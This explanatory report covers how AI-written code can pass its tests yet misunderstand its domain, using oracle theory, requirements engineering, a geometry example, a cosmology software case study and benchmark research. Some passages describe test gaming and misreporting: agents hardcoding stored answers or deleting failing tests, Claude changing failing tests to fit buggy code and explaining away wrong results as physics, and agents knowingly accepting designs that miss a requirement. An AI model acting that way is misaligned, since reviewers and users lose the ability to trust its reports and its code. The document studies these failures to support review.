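# Detecting AI-written software that passes its tests but misunderstands its domain

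## How code can pass its tests and still be wrong about its subject

Coding agents are AI systems that read, write and run code over many steps to complete a software task. People usually rely on tests to decide whether an agent's program is fit to use, because tests take little effort to run and clearly pass or fail. Tests are good at finding crashes, typing errors and features that stopped working after a change, but they are much worse at finding misunderstandings of the subject. Every program that calculates something about the world depends on a domain model, which is a set of beliefs about the subject, such as which years have 366 days, which customers qualify for a refund or how heat moves through a wall. If one of those beliefs is false, the program can run without errors, pass every test its author thought of, and still return wrong results.

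The problem is older than AI, and the terms used to describe it come partly from research on software testing and partly from requirements engineering, which studies how to establish what a system should do. Coding agents have made it more common to have working code before anyone has written down the rules it should obey. Castle and Rubeck (2026) describe the typical case in *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches*, drawing on their experience with a business system. An agent's patch follows the prompt, matches the local style and passes the available tests, but a subject expert then sees that it breaks a policy that appeared nowhere in the code or its tests.

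### Tests and oracles

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) describes a test as having four parts: an input, the program, the output, and the test oracle, which decides whether the output is correct. A test suite is a collection of such tests. The oracle may be a stored answer, a rule, another program or a person. The paper's example is a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. For 1900 the function should return "no", because years divisible by 100 are not leap years unless they are also divisible by 400. To judge the output, the oracle needs a source for that fact.

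A programmer who believes that every fourth year is a leap year will write a program that is right for every year from 1901 to 2099, because 2000 is divisible by 400. The program will pass a test suite that uses the birth dates of living customers, however many customers the suite includes.

Many different functions can pass the same test suite. A leap-year function gives one of two answers for each year. If a suite tests 100 years out of a range of 10,000, the other 9,900 answers are unchecked, so 2^9,900 different functions pass it. Nearly all of them are too absurd for anyone to write, but a few follow a simple, believable but false rule, and these are dangerous because people and coding agents do write them.

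Castle and Rubeck had the model GPT-5.4-mini build a synthetic application whose policies were revealed one example at a time, and compared three versions of the result. All three passed the same 8 approved cases. Of 21 withheld cases, the version built from the raw examples passed 14, a version rebuilt from a reviewed written statement of the policy passed 17, and the version kept by the repair process passed 16. The experiment used only one model and one order of examples, so it cannot rank the three methods, but it does show that code can pass every approved case and still fail several others.

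Computers can generate millions of test inputs, but testers also need an oracle, a way to tell whether each output is correct. Finding one is often the hard part, and testers call this the oracle problem. Elaine Weyuker's early and influential 1982 paper, *On Testing Non-testable Programs*, calls a program "non-testable" if no oracle exists for it or if working out the right answer is too difficult in practice. Much scientific software fits this definition, since people write it to find answers they do not already have. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 review by Barr, Harman and colleagues, found that methods for generating inputs had advanced a great deal over nearly four decades while methods for judging outputs had lagged. It notes that where no automatic method is adequate, a person who knows the informal expectations and norms of the field must judge the output.

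Barr and colleagues also define terms for describing how an oracle can fail. They compare a real oracle D with the "ground truth" G, an imaginary oracle that always gives the right verdict. D is sound if everything it accepts is right, written D(a) ⇒ G(a) for a program behaviour a, so an unsound oracle lets errors through. D is complete if it accepts everything that is right, written G(a) ⇒ D(a), so an incomplete oracle raises false alarms by reporting errors in acceptable code. D is also a partial function, so it returns no verdict for some behaviours. The suite of customers' birth dates has this last weakness because none of its stored answers, though all correct, concerns 1900.

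Unsoundness, by contrast, can arise when the oracle shares the program's mistake. Mughal and Bilal point out that an oracle derived from existing code accepts whatever the code currently does, so it can detect later changes but not existing bugs. A similar problem arises when one agent writes both the program and its expected answers from the same false belief. For example, a test that expects 1900 to be a leap year would pass the faulty program and fail a correct one.

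### The assumption between the program and the world

Requirements engineering has a formula that shows where an error of understanding sits. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set out the framework in 1997 in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*, and *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) states it in the usual letters:

K, S ⊢ R

R is the requirement, a condition the customer wants to be true in the world. S is the specification, which describes what the machine must do at its boundary with the world, in terms of only the inputs it can sense and the outputs it can produce. K is domain knowledge, which consists of statements about the world that are true whether or not anyone builds the machine. The sign ⊢ means that R follows logically from K and S together. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, writes E, for "environment", in place of K, and stresses that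 R must follow without any further knowledge of the environment.

Jackson's example of a lift shows why K is necessary. The customer wants the car to stop at the right floor. The control software can only switch a motor on and off and read a sensor that comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor. K includes the fact that a rising car travels a further 8 inches after the motor stops. If the software switches off the motor as soon as the sensor comes on, the car stops a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is close enough. If worn brakes let the car travel 12 inches instead, the software behaves as before and still satisfies S, but the car stops 3.75 inches too high.

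The derivation of R from K and S is still valid in that case. The software and its specification are unchanged, and only the premise about the brakes is now false. So even a mathematical proof that a program satisfies S does not protect against a false K. In *A reference model for requirements engineering*, Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023) explain this to their students by distinguishing two kinds of proof: a mathematical proof of a statement about a model, and empirical evidence that the model fits the world.

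Their main illustration is an aircraft that overran a runway. The requirement is that the pilot can engage reverse thrust if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway. The computer cannot sense that directly, so the designers relied on two assumptions: the wheels turn exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway, and the wheel sensors send pulses exactly when the wheels turn. The specification allows reverse thrust exactly when pulses arrive, which satisfies the requirement if both assumptions hold. On a wet runway, the tyres slid over the water without turning, so the first assumption was false. No pulses arrived, and the software met its specification but locked out reverse thrust when the pilot needed it. The lecture simplifies a real accident at Warsaw in 1993, in which the reversers depended on the load on both main landing-gear legs and investigators mainly blamed the crew's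 decisions.

K can also be true in one place and false in another. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, imagines a door lock that opens with a password. The software works as specified in both an office and a care home, but the lock keeps strangers out only in the office, where staff keep their passwords to themselves. Residents of the care home share passwords because they cannot remember them. K can become false over time as well. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026), which applies the formula to machine learning systems, counts assumptions that change over time among the common causes of failure.

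In Jackson's scheme, a good specification lets a programmer work without knowing anything about the environment, because somebody else has already studied it. A coding agent rarely receives such a specification. The user types something close to R, and the agent has to supply S and K itself. S ends up in the code, where a reviewer can read it, but K may not be written down anywhere.

### The three-point circle

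A small geometry problem shows all this. A program receives three points in the plane and must return the radius of the smallest circle that contains them, where a point on the edge counts as inside. The agent's code returns the radius of the circle that passes through all three points. It correctly applies the textbook formula for that radius, abc/(4A), where a, b and c are the side lengths of the triangle and A is its area.

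In the formula, R is the request for the smallest containing circle, S is "return abc/4A", and K is the belief that the smallest circle containing three points passes through all three. If K were true, the code would satisfy R. K is true for acute triangles, whose angles are all below 90 degrees, but false for triangles with an angle above 90 degrees. For the points (0,0), (10,0) and (5,1), the right answer is 5. The first two points are 10 apart, so no circle containing both can have a radius below 5, and the circle of radius 5 centred halfway between them also contains the third point, which is only 1 away from the centre. The code returns 13, the radius of the circle through all three points, which has its centre at (5,−12).

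| Points | Triangle | Right answer | Code's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0), (6,0), (3,4) | acute | 3.125 | 3.125 |
| (0,0), (14,0), (5,12) | acute | 8.125 | 8.125 |
| (0,0), (10,0), (5,5) | right-angled | 5 | 5 |
| (0,0), (10,0), (5,1) | obtuse | 5 | 13 |
| (0,0), (10,0), (5,0.1) | obtuse | 5 | 125.05 |

A test suite containing only acute triangles passes, however many it includes, because no acute triangle distinguishes the two circles. A programmer who pictures a typical triangle could easily make this mistake, and in one experiment many coding agents did.

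The example also shows how a repair can leave the error in place. If the three points lie on a line, the area A is zero and the program crashes on a division by zero, which even a non-expert can recognise as a failure. Suppose a user reports that the program fails on (0,0), (10,0) and (5,0), and the agent adds a special case that returns half the greatest distance between the points when they lie on a line. The program now returns 5, which is correct, and the new test passes. Researchers call such a change a plausible patch, meaning one that passes the given tests whether or not it is correct. If the middle point is raised by a tenth of a unit, the program returns 125.05, although the correct answer is still 5.

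### Four kinds of error

A program's wrong output can have causes other than a false K. Jackson separates ordinary programming errors, for which he cites the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, from failures in which the software satisfies its specification but produces results nobody intended. He divides these failures into requirements that the engineers failed to identify, requirements that they expressed obscurely, and faulty reasoning about the environment. Easterbrook makes a similar division with four questions. Does the program satisfy its specification? Does the specification satisfy the stated requirements, if the stated domain properties hold? Did the engineers find and understand all the relevant requirements? Did they find and understand all the relevant domain properties? The first question has an objective answer when the specification is precise, and Easterbrook thinks a computer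 could in principle supply it. Answering the last two requires knowledge of the people and the world outside the program.

A coding slip is a failure on Easterbrook's first question. If the agent had typed 2 instead of 4 in the formula, the program would return 6.25 for the first triangle in the table, and even a basic test would catch it. A careful reader can find slips even in code that no test reaches, because the code doesn't match its author's comments and explanations. With a false domain model, however, the code, comments and explanation all agree.

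If the user had asked only for "the circle for these three points", the request would have been ambiguous. A reader could reasonably take it to mean the circle through them, and 13 would be a defensible answer. Testing can't determine which reading is right, so the remedy is to ask the user. The request in the example is clear because it includes the words "smallest" and "contains".

Jackson's and Easterbrook's lists do not cover deliberate gaming of the tests, because both had in mind engineers who wanted the system to work. An agent that works towards a passing result may write a program that recognises the inputs in the suite and returns stored answers, or it may delete a failing test, even if it understands the geometry correctly. Any fresh inputs, including acute triangles, will expose the stored answers, but acute triangles will not expose the false belief about circles. Similarly,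 a search through the agent's working notes may turn up a plan to cheat, but a sincerely mistaken agent leaves notes that are consistent and confident.

So a reviewer who has ruled out slips and cheating has learned little about whether K is true. To discover that K is false, someone needs information that does not come from K, such as a textbook, a measurement, a program with a different origin, or a person who knows the subject. The test suite will include the obtuse triangle only if someone thinks to ask about shapes other than the typical one.

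These kinds sometimes overlap. Jackson recounts that during the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a control panel showed a valve as shut when it was open. The indicator registered whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that moved the valve, so a test of the indicator's wiring would have passed. Jackson attributes the mistake to a failure to state explicitly what "shut" referred to, which makes it a fault of expression. One could equally call it a false belief that the valve always follows its current.

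A reviewer looking for a false K first asks where the tests' expected answers came from and plants small errors in the program to see whether the tests catch them. The reviewer then lists the program's assumptions and checks each against an outside source. Next, the reviewer tests general properties on generated inputs, then tests rules for how the output must change when an input changes in a known way. After that, the reviewer compares the program with a trusted existing one, compares several independently written versions with each other, and then checks the code against a written specification. Experts in the subject review the code and its results last because their time is the scarcest resource.

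## Checking where the expected answers came from and what the tests can detect

To audit an existing test suite, a reviewer first lists each test's input, its expected answer and the source of that answer, such as a textbook example, a published measurement, a policy clause or a hand calculation. The reviewer then counts the answers that came from the program itself, since those cannot reveal errors already in the program. Next, the reviewer finds out who wrote each test and whether the agent could edit it. It is worth measuring how sensitive the tests are to errors only after these steps.

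Mughal and Bilal suggest asking what one would cite to defend a test's verdict. They sort the answers into seven sources: the current code, a description of the intended behaviour, a separate program, an earlier version, a person's judgement, an AI model's own knowledge, and basic signs of failure such as a crash. Of the 83 studies of AI-written oracles in their review, 35 relied mainly on a description, 17 on the code or its existing tests, and 17 on the model's own knowledge. A number generated from a model's own knowledge looks the same in a test file as one from a textbook, so a reviewer should open any source a test cites and confirm that the value is there.

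The three-point circle program, which wrongly uses the circle through all three points, shows why the source and the input both matter. Here are three tests that an agent might write for it:

| Points | Expected answer | Source of the answer | Result with the faulty program |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0), (6,0), (3,4) | 3.125 | Calculation by hand | Pass |
| (0,0), (10,0), (5,1) | 13 | The program's own output | Pass |
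| (0,0), (10,0), (5,1) | 5 | Half the distance between the farthest points | Fail |

The first test has a correct expected answer but cannot detect the error, because the program is right for acute triangles. The second test uses an input that could expose the error, but its expected answer was copied from the program's wrong output. If someone later corrects the program, that test will fail, and an agent told to make all tests pass may put the error back. Reviewers can often recognise copied answers by their long strings of decimals, or by a version history in which the code and the expected answer changed together.

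### The spectroxide case

A detailed example of copied answers comes from cosmology. The cosmic microwave background is radiation left over from the early universe. Its spectrum is almost exactly that of an ideal warm body, but any energy released early on would have distorted it slightly. *spectroxide* (Baker, Liu and Mishra-Sharma, December 2026) describes a program that calculates these distortions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote all of the program, including about 12,000 lines of Rust, a Python interface and over 950 tests.

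Claude built the first version in about 21 hours of active time over two days, with 101 tests. The three physicists then spent about three weeks directing further work. They mostly judged the program by its plots and printed diagnostics and rarely read the source code. They describe five physics errors, none of which the full test suite caught at the time. They found all five by physical reasoning.

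The largest error concerned bremsstrahlung, the radiation that electrons emit when nearby ions deflect them. The program wrongly divided the strength of this process by the electron density, which made it about 10^11 times too weak. The error went unnoticed through 375 tests. Some of these depended on bremsstrahlung, but Claude had taken all their expected values from the program's own output. The error also made no visible difference when the simulated energy arrived as heat, because another process, double Compton emission, dominates in that case. A physicist found the problem by comparing the program's results for injected photons with published ones.

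Checking the units would have exposed the error sooner. The program measures time by how often photons collide with electrons, and in those units the bremsstrahlung coefficient should be a pure number, but the extra division by a density left it in cubic metres. The size of the error therefore depended on the choice of units. If the program had measured length in centimetres, the same mistake would have weakened the process by a factor of 10^5 instead of 10^11. Baker and colleagues began to require a units check for every rate in the program, and they report that physics errors then became rarer and less severe. They add that a single test against an independently calculated value for how strongly the early plasma absorbs low-frequency photons would also have exposed the error immediately.

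The second error was in the formula for absorption. When matter and radiation have the same temperature, matter absorbs photons exactly as fast as it emits them, but the program's formula left out the factor that ensures this. As a result, the ratio of a central type of distortion to the energy injected came out as 0.66 instead of about 1.16. The missing factor is a pure number, so checking the units would not have revealed the error. Without guidance, Claude tended to test whether the program agreed with itself, and a consistently wrong ratio passes such tests. The physicists had to insist on checking the equilibrium condition, because Claude explained the low value as a real physical effect. It had defended the bremsstrahlung results in a similar way.

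In two more errors, the total energy was correct but its effect on the spectrum was wrong. The program's numerical method loses a little energy at each time step, so the program adds a small correction. Claude gave this correction an arbitrary shape, which built up over hundreds of steps into a false signal. It should have had the shape of a slightly warmer background, which observers cannot detect and which the program later subtracts. The other error involved the low-frequency photons that the plasma absorbs. Their energy should heat the electrons, which then distort the spectrum by scattering other photons, but Claude had the program return the energy directly as uniform warming. Tests of energy conservation cannot detect this mistake, because the total is right.

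The fifth error removed a small effect. As the universe expands, matter cools faster than radiation, so the electrons should be slightly cooler than the photons. The program's formula made the two temperatures exactly equal whenever no energy was injected. The missing effect distorts the spectrum by about 3 parts in a billion, while the tests injected energy at about 1 part in 100,000, so no test was sensitive enough to reveal it. A physicist noticed the error only when reading the equation in a draft of the paper.

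After Claude corrected that formula, the team asked separate AI agents to audit the electron temperature calculation, and these agents reported no remaining problems. The physicists then compared the cooling effect with published tables from CosmoTherm, an established program for the same physics, and the results disagreed. The development agent dismissed the difference as expected until a physicist checked the temperature directly. The agent then traced the difference to a second error in the same calculation, a missing normalisation in the cooling term. AI reviewers had found real faults elsewhere in the program, especially when the team told them that somebody else had written the code and asked for a critical rebuttal. They also raised false alarms that took a physicist to dismiss.

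During peer review, a referee's own AI review found two more defects. One was in a calculation that existed in both Rust and Python. Claude had earlier corrected the Rust version but not the Python one. The team then added a parity suite, which compares the two versions at several hundred points and runs after every change. Its first run found five more disagreements. A suite like this can detect differences between the versions, but not an error that Claude had put into both.

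The case comes from one project, so it cannot show how often coding agents make such errors. Claude Code's default settings deleted the session logs after 30 days, so the account is based on about 500 saved changes and the team's notes. The number of tests was clearly a poor guide to whether the code was correct, though. Baker and colleagues mentioned about 400 tests in an abstract from April 2026, and the suite more than doubled by December, but 375 tests had not caught the bremsstrahlung error.

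### What AI models write when asked for an expected answer

An AI model that writes a test can usually see the program it is testing. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025), a research roadmap, found that 75% of the AI methods it examined for writing oracles gave the model the program under test, while 30% gave it a specification. A model that sees the program may describe what the code does instead of what it should do. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, 2024) tested four models of that time on code from 24 Java projects and found that they mostly described what the code did. Descriptive names for tests and variables helped, presumably because they hint at the code's purpose.

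In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) measured the effect on real bugs using 318 Java methods, each with a buggy and a repaired version. They asked 11 models to write tests from one version or the other, then ran every test on both. When the models saw the repaired code, 8.51% of their tests exposed the bug by failing on the buggy version and passing on the repaired one. When the models saw the buggy code, only 2.98% did. The share of tests that treated the bug as correct behaviour, passing on the buggy version and failing on the repaired one, rose from 0.46% to 3.84%. Most of the other tests that passed on the buggy code also passed on the repaired code, so the most common weakness was missing the bug.

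More capable models were no safer, since the models that wrote the most bug-exposing tests from repaired code also wrote the most bug-preserving tests from buggy code. A plausible reason is that a model that reads code accurately also reproduces the code's bugs in its tests.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis studied what happens when a project keeps such tests (*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, 2026). They planted faults in 145 past changes to SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, Python libraries for scientific computing, quantum computing and data analysis. They kept only faults that the project's own tests missed but some other test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote tests for the changed code. Between 8% and 17% of its tests passed only on the faulty version, while 2.4% to 4.8% passed only on the correct one. In one case, the planted fault reversed a check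 so that an ordinary call to a SciPy function raised an error, and the new test required that error.

When the researchers followed these tests through the project's later changes, 83% to 91% still protected their fault at the end. In nearly all the other cases, developers had rewritten the faulty code for unrelated reasons. The exact rates may not apply to other agents because the faults were artificial and the model was small. The rates are higher than those Zhao and colleagues reported, perhaps because Claude could revise each test up to six times until it passed on the faulty code.

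Tools that generate tests normally include that revision step, and they usually discard any test that keeps failing. In this experiment, they would have discarded every test that revealed a fault. A reviewer should therefore ask to see the tests that an agent wrote and then deleted or changed, since a failing test may be the only sign that the code doesn't match its purpose. Baker and colleagues saw Claude change failing tests to fit the spectroxide code.

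AI-written tests can still be very useful once the code is right. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) compared them with existing human tests on 29 real Python bugs. The AI-written tests, which drew on extra context from the project, detected 69% of the bugs, while the human tests detected 17.2%. The comparison was about regression testing, which checks that later changes haven't broken working behaviour, and the human tests were general ones, not written to catch these bugs.

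### Separating the tests from the code

A model copies fewer of the code's mistakes into its tests if it can't see the code while writing them. Zhao and colleagues had each model first write a short description of what a method was meant to do, then write tests from the description alone. The share of tests that exposed the bug rose from 2.98% to 4.50%, and the share that preserved it fell from 3.84% to 2.69%. Giving the model both the description and the code helped much less. The gain is limited because the model still bases the description on buggy code, so a misunderstanding in the code can carry over into the description and then the tests. A description from the customer or a subject expert doesn't depend on the code, so it avoids this problem.

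*EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) went further and gave testing and repair to separate agents. The test agent sees the bug report and the unrepaired code but never the proposed repair. The system checks that the new test fails on the unrepaired code, then freezes the test so that the repair agent can't weaken it. Separating the agents also helps with a common problem in which an agent overlooks a case, writes a test that overlooks it too, and submits its work when that test passes.

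The quality of the tests mattered as much as the separation. The researchers used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from Python projects with hidden official tests. A repair agent running Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B solved 61.2% of the problems without added tests, 57.3% with tests from a separate copy of the same model, and 65.3% with tests from the stronger GPT-5.6-sol. The Qwen model produced a test that failed on the original code and passed on the official repair in 22.2% of its attempts, compared with 87.8% for GPT-5.6-sol. So a wrong test can lead an agent to damage a good repair. Tao and colleagues also warn that separate agents may misread a problem in the same way.

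These results suggest recording three facts about each test during an audit: whether its author had seen the code, whether the test failed before the code was written or repaired, and whether the coding agent had permission to change the test. None of these facts proves that the expected answer is right, but a reviewer can use them to decide which answers to check first.

### Planting errors to measure sensitivity

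Mutation testing measures how well a test suite detects errors. A tool makes one small change to the program, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign, and runs the tests on the altered copy, called a mutant. A mutant is "killed" if any test fails and "survives" if every test passes. The mutation score is the number of mutants killed divided by the number created.

Suppose a program grants a refund when a purchase is at most 30 days old, and its tests use purchases that are 10 and 45 days old. Changing "at most 30" to "less than 30" affects only purchases that are exactly 30 days old, so both tests still pass. The changed program, or mutant, survives, which shows the reviewer that no test covers day 30. A new test for day 30 would kill the mutant, but its expected answer has to come from the refund policy. If the agent copies the answer from the program instead, the mutation score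 rises without anyone checking whether the program follows the policy.

Surviving mutants are common even in mature projects. In the study by Charoosaei and colleagues, the projects' own tests killed 58.6% of the mutants in SciPy, 54.0% in Qiskit and 16.0% in pandas. Some survivors are equivalent mutants, whose changes have no effect on any output, and no general method can identify them all. However, an AI model wrote tests that killed 41% of the survivors in SciPy and Qiskit and 72% in pandas, so many survivors did mark real gaps in the projects' tests.

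A high mutation score is weaker evidence about the domain model. Standard tools swap arithmetic, comparison and logical operators, change constants and alter returned values. In the circle program's formula, abc/(4A), replacing 4 with 5 changes the answer for the acute triangle from 3.125 to 2.5, and replacing the division with multiplication changes it to 7,200. Testing that one triangle therefore kills both mutants, along with the other standard mutants of this formula, even though the formula is wrong for every obtuse triangle. The mutants are all small changes to the agent's own formula, but the real fault is a missing case, which changing a single symbol would not add.

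In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026), Zhao, Zhou and Cohen used over 100,000 AI-written tests to examine how well such scores predict the detection of real bugs. When the code given to the model was correct and the aim was to catch later bugs, mutation scores helped to compare models. When the code might already be wrong, the researchers judged mutation analysis inapplicable because it requires every test to pass on the current program. Testers must therefore first remove any test that fails, including those that have found the bug. The researchers also found coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, unreliable in this situation.

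Reviewers can get more from the method by planting mistakes that a person might make about the subject. In a correct leap-year program, they could delete the exception for years divisible by 100. If the suite still passes, it could not have caught an agent's program that lacked the exception. Reviewers can also delete whole effects. If the physicists had removed the cooling of matter from a correct version of spectroxide, every test would probably have passed, since the faulty version lacked that effect and passed them all. Someone has to think of the right mistakes to plant, which takes some knowledge of the subject.

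### How many wrong patches pass a real suite

Adding new tests to a suite and counting the programs that now fail gives a more direct measure of the suite's gaps. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) did this for SWE-bench, the source of SWE-bench Verified. Each problem includes a repair by the project's developers and the tests that accompanied it. The researchers had GPT-4o write extra tests, then ran them on the developers' repair and on agents' patches that had already passed. When a patch behaved differently from the repair, two of the researchers examined the case by hand.

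The researchers found 36 problems with insufficient tests across two subsets of the benchmark, Lite and Verified. Among the patches that had passed the tests for those problems, 170 of 599 (28.4%) were wrong in Lite and 92 of 584 (15.7%) were wrong in Verified. The researchers also corrected the program that reads the test results, which had misread many of them. Altogether, they identified 345 wrong patches that the benchmark had counted as correct.

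The percentages cover only problems with known gaps in their tests, so they do not estimate how often agents' patches are wrong in general. The count of 36 problems is probably too low, because the method could examine only problems that at least one agent appeared to have solved, and the new tests also had gaps. Of the 36 problems, 26 were in SWE-bench Verified, even though 93 professional developers had reviewed its tests and problem descriptions.

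One of the wrong patches contains an error that resembles a misunderstanding of the domain. The task was to make a curve-fitting function in seaborn, a Python plotting library, handle missing data. In the official test, x and y values were missing from the same rows. An agent's patch discarded missing x values and missing y values separately, which passes that test. But when only an x value is missing, the two lists have different lengths and the function stops with an error. The patch treated x and y as independent lists, although each pair of values describes one observation.

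UTBoost depended on a repair that the researchers could trust. EXECCRITIC generates its tests for the same benchmark before any repair exists, which is closer to a reviewer's usual position. The Qwen results show that tests generated this way are much less reliable.

### What a run of passes can establish

If a program fails on a fraction p of the inputs it will receive, the chance that n randomly chosen inputs all pass is

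(1 − p)^n

Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of approximately 3/n. After 200 random tests with no failures, the bound is about 1.5%. A program with a failure rate that high would pass all 200 tests only about 5% of the time. For many purposes, 1.5% is still a lot of errors, since a program that handles 10,000 cases a day could get 150 of them wrong.

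Rare errors are much harder to find. An error might show on only 419 inputs in a million, a rate taken from an experiment with independently written programs. The chance that 200 random tests all miss such an error is 0.999581^200, or about 92%. With 1,000 tests, the chance is about 66%. It takes about 7,150 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once.

How often an error appears depends partly on what the reviewer tests. Three points chosen at random in a square form an obtuse triangle about 73% of the time, so a handful of random tests of the circle function alone would almost certainly include one. In a larger program that seldom uses the function, the same error might appear on only a few inputs in a million. Testing each calculation separately can therefore save thousands of tests.

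The arithmetic also assumes that every expected answer is right. If the answers come from the program itself, the tests will pass however often the program is wrong, and 7,150 of them will reveal no more than 200. The inputs must also be drawn at random from the full range the program will receive in use. The birth dates of living customers did not meet this condition for the leap-year function.

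## Finding and checking the assumptions behind the code

After auditing the tests, a reviewer can look for false beliefs directly by listing the assumptions that make up K in the formula K, S ⊢ R and checking each against an outside source.

Take the refund program again. Suppose a shop asks for it in one sentence: "Refund customers who return an item within 30 days." The agent's code subtracts the order date from the return date, compares the result with 30, and pays back the item's list price. The code contains no slips, but it rests on at least four beliefs about the shop's policy:

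| Assumption | Where the reviewer finds it | Result of checking the shop's returns policy |
|---|---|---|
| The limit is 30 days | The request | Supported |
| The 30 days start when the customer orders | A date calculation in the code | Refuted: they start on delivery |
| The customer gets back the list price | The agent's plan | Refuted: the customer gets back the amount paid |
| Customers can return every kind of item | The code never checks the kind of item | Unresolved: the policy omits gift cards |

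### Drawing the assumptions out

A reviewer can start with the request. *TestJack* (2026), which describes a way to audit coding benchmarks, counts a requirement as explicit if an auditor can quote a clause of the request that states it, and as implicit otherwise. A reviewer can apply the same criterion to everything the code does. The shop's sentence includes "30 days" but doesn't state when they start, so the agent must have supplied the starting point. *TestJack* adds that agents may recognise an implicit requirement and still skip it, since training that rewards passing tests gives no credit for untested behaviour.

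These gaps are easiest to find before the agent writes any code. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) points out that it is hard to tell afterwards which assumptions came from the developer and which from the agent. The framework offers 40 practices for making expectations explicit in the specification, the plan and the task list. For example, if the plan includes the step "count the days since the order", the shop can correct it in one sentence.

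Reviewers can also ask the agent what it assumed, but the wording of the question matters. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) studies agents that consider a design that meets a requirement but settle for one that doesn't. In one task, an agent had to repair failed fields in a data record "while preserving" those already correct. It chose a design that could overwrite the correct fields, noting that this was "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". Wang and Zhang sort such excuses into four types: reinterpreting the requirement, assuming that some situations won't arise, accepting a weaker version, and seeing a conflict with another requirement.

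An agent that has justified departing from a requirement tends to accept the same justification when it reviews its work. On DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks, GPT-5.6-Luna solved 43.4% unaided and 44.2% when asked to check its plan for mistakes. Wang and Zhang instead asked the agent, just before it wrote code, to advise the people who had written the task by reporting each requirement it had decided to handle differently, what it had chosen to do, and why. They then told it that the task would not change and had it check each choice against the description. The success rate rose to 49.6%, and over four runs the average rose from 44.3% to 50.2%. Without the adviser role, the gain disappeared. But the method finds departures from a written request, so it would probably miss the shop's order-date problem, which contradicts nothing in the request.

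An agent often states its assumptions outright in its reasoning and comments, especially near words such as "probably" or "should be enough". The assumptions behind constants are harder to find. For each number, a reviewer should be able to name the unit, the source and the conditions under which it holds. In Jackson's lift, for example, the 8 inches holds only while the brakes are in good condition. Default values and missing cases are assumptions too, as in the gift card example.

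Assumptions are easier to check when each is written as a full sentence that could be false. For the three-point circle, a reviewer can easily look up and refute the sentence "the smallest circle containing three points passes through all three", but will find little to dispute in the note "uses abc/(4A)".

### Choosing an authority

The reviewer has to check a formula against a textbook, a standard or a paper, including the conditions under which it applies. A reviewer who only looks up abc/(4A), for example, will miss the error in the circle program. For a library function, the reviewer reads the documentation for the installed version and runs a small example. Running existing code is safer than trusting its function names. The reviewer checks a business rule against the current policy or with the person responsible for it.

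The reviewer then marks each assumption as supported, refuted or unresolved. Unresolved assumptions become questions for the user or a subject expert. An AI model can do much of the searching if it has to quote the passage it relies on and the reviewer checks that passage in the source. Another model's agreement does not count as authoritative evidence, because both models may make the same mistake.

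### How often agents' claims are wrong

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this kind of checking on a large scale in *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*. They had four models, two versions each of DeepSeek and Qwen, attempt the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of large changes to real software projects. This produced 400 trajectories, which are full records of an agent's reasoning, commands and results. They chose open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because commercial models usually hide their full reasoning.

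GPT-5.6-Luna extracted every checkable claim about the task from the reasoning. It found 76,537 claims, or about 191 per trajectory, in less than a fifth of the text. A checking agent based on the same model then compared each claim with the task description, the original code and the library documentation. It had no access to the patch or the test results, and it had to cite evidence for each claim it supported or refuted. It supported 81.8% of the claims, refuted 11.2% and left 7.1% unresolved. The researchers examined 896 of the refuted claims by hand and agreed that 86.3% of them were false, which lowers the estimated share of false claims to 9.6%. This is a minimum, because they did not search for false claims that the checking agent had missed.

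| Subject of the claim | Share of all claims | Share refuted, before the correction |
|---|---|---|
| How the existing code or a library behaves | 43.9% | 13.5% |
| Where the existing code falls short of the task | 2.3% | at least 10.2% |
| What the task requires | 31.9% | 5.5% |
| Whether a proposed method will achieve the required result | 22.0% | 14.7% |

The agents were wrong about existing code more than twice as often as about the requirements. They could read the requirements in the benchmark's detailed task descriptions, but they had to infer the behaviour of code they had read only in part. With a request as short as the shop's, they would probably misjudge the requirements more often. The study also counted a claim as faulty only if the available sources contradicted it, so a false belief about heat flow or a shop's customers could easily have been counted as unresolved.

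Only 11.3% of the confirmed faulty claims referred to something that did not exist or to the wrong object. More than half described the right object wrongly. Another quarter extended a true statement to cases where it does not hold, which is also the mistake in the circle program. Checking that every function and file exists will therefore catch few of these errors.

### Which claims deserve a reviewer's time

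Of the 212 trajectories that solved their task, 205 (96.7%) contained at least one faulty claim, as did 186 of the 188 that failed. Knowing that a trajectory contains a faulty claim therefore raises its estimated chance of failure only from 47.0% to 47.6%. The number of faulty claims is not much more informative. Failed trajectories averaged 25.2 and successful ones 17.9, but mostly because the failed ones contained more claims of every kind. The two trajectories with the most faulty claims, 128 each, both succeeded.

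Many faulty claims do no harm because the agent discovers the mistake in time. One agent assumed that a library treated versions 5.4 and 5.4.0 as equal, and corrected itself when its own check failed. Other faulty claims are harmless because they concern code that the patch does not rely on.

Incorrect patches often stem from a few false claims in the agent's reasoning. For each failed patch, the researchers wrote a repair and then searched the reasoning for false claims that led to the defects. They found 182 such claims and traced 127 of the 188 incorrect patches (67.6%) to at least one of them. They then returned each agent to the point just before it submitted its patch and sent a message correcting one claim. The agent fixed the linked defect in 162 of the 182 cases (89.0%), usually with a small edit.

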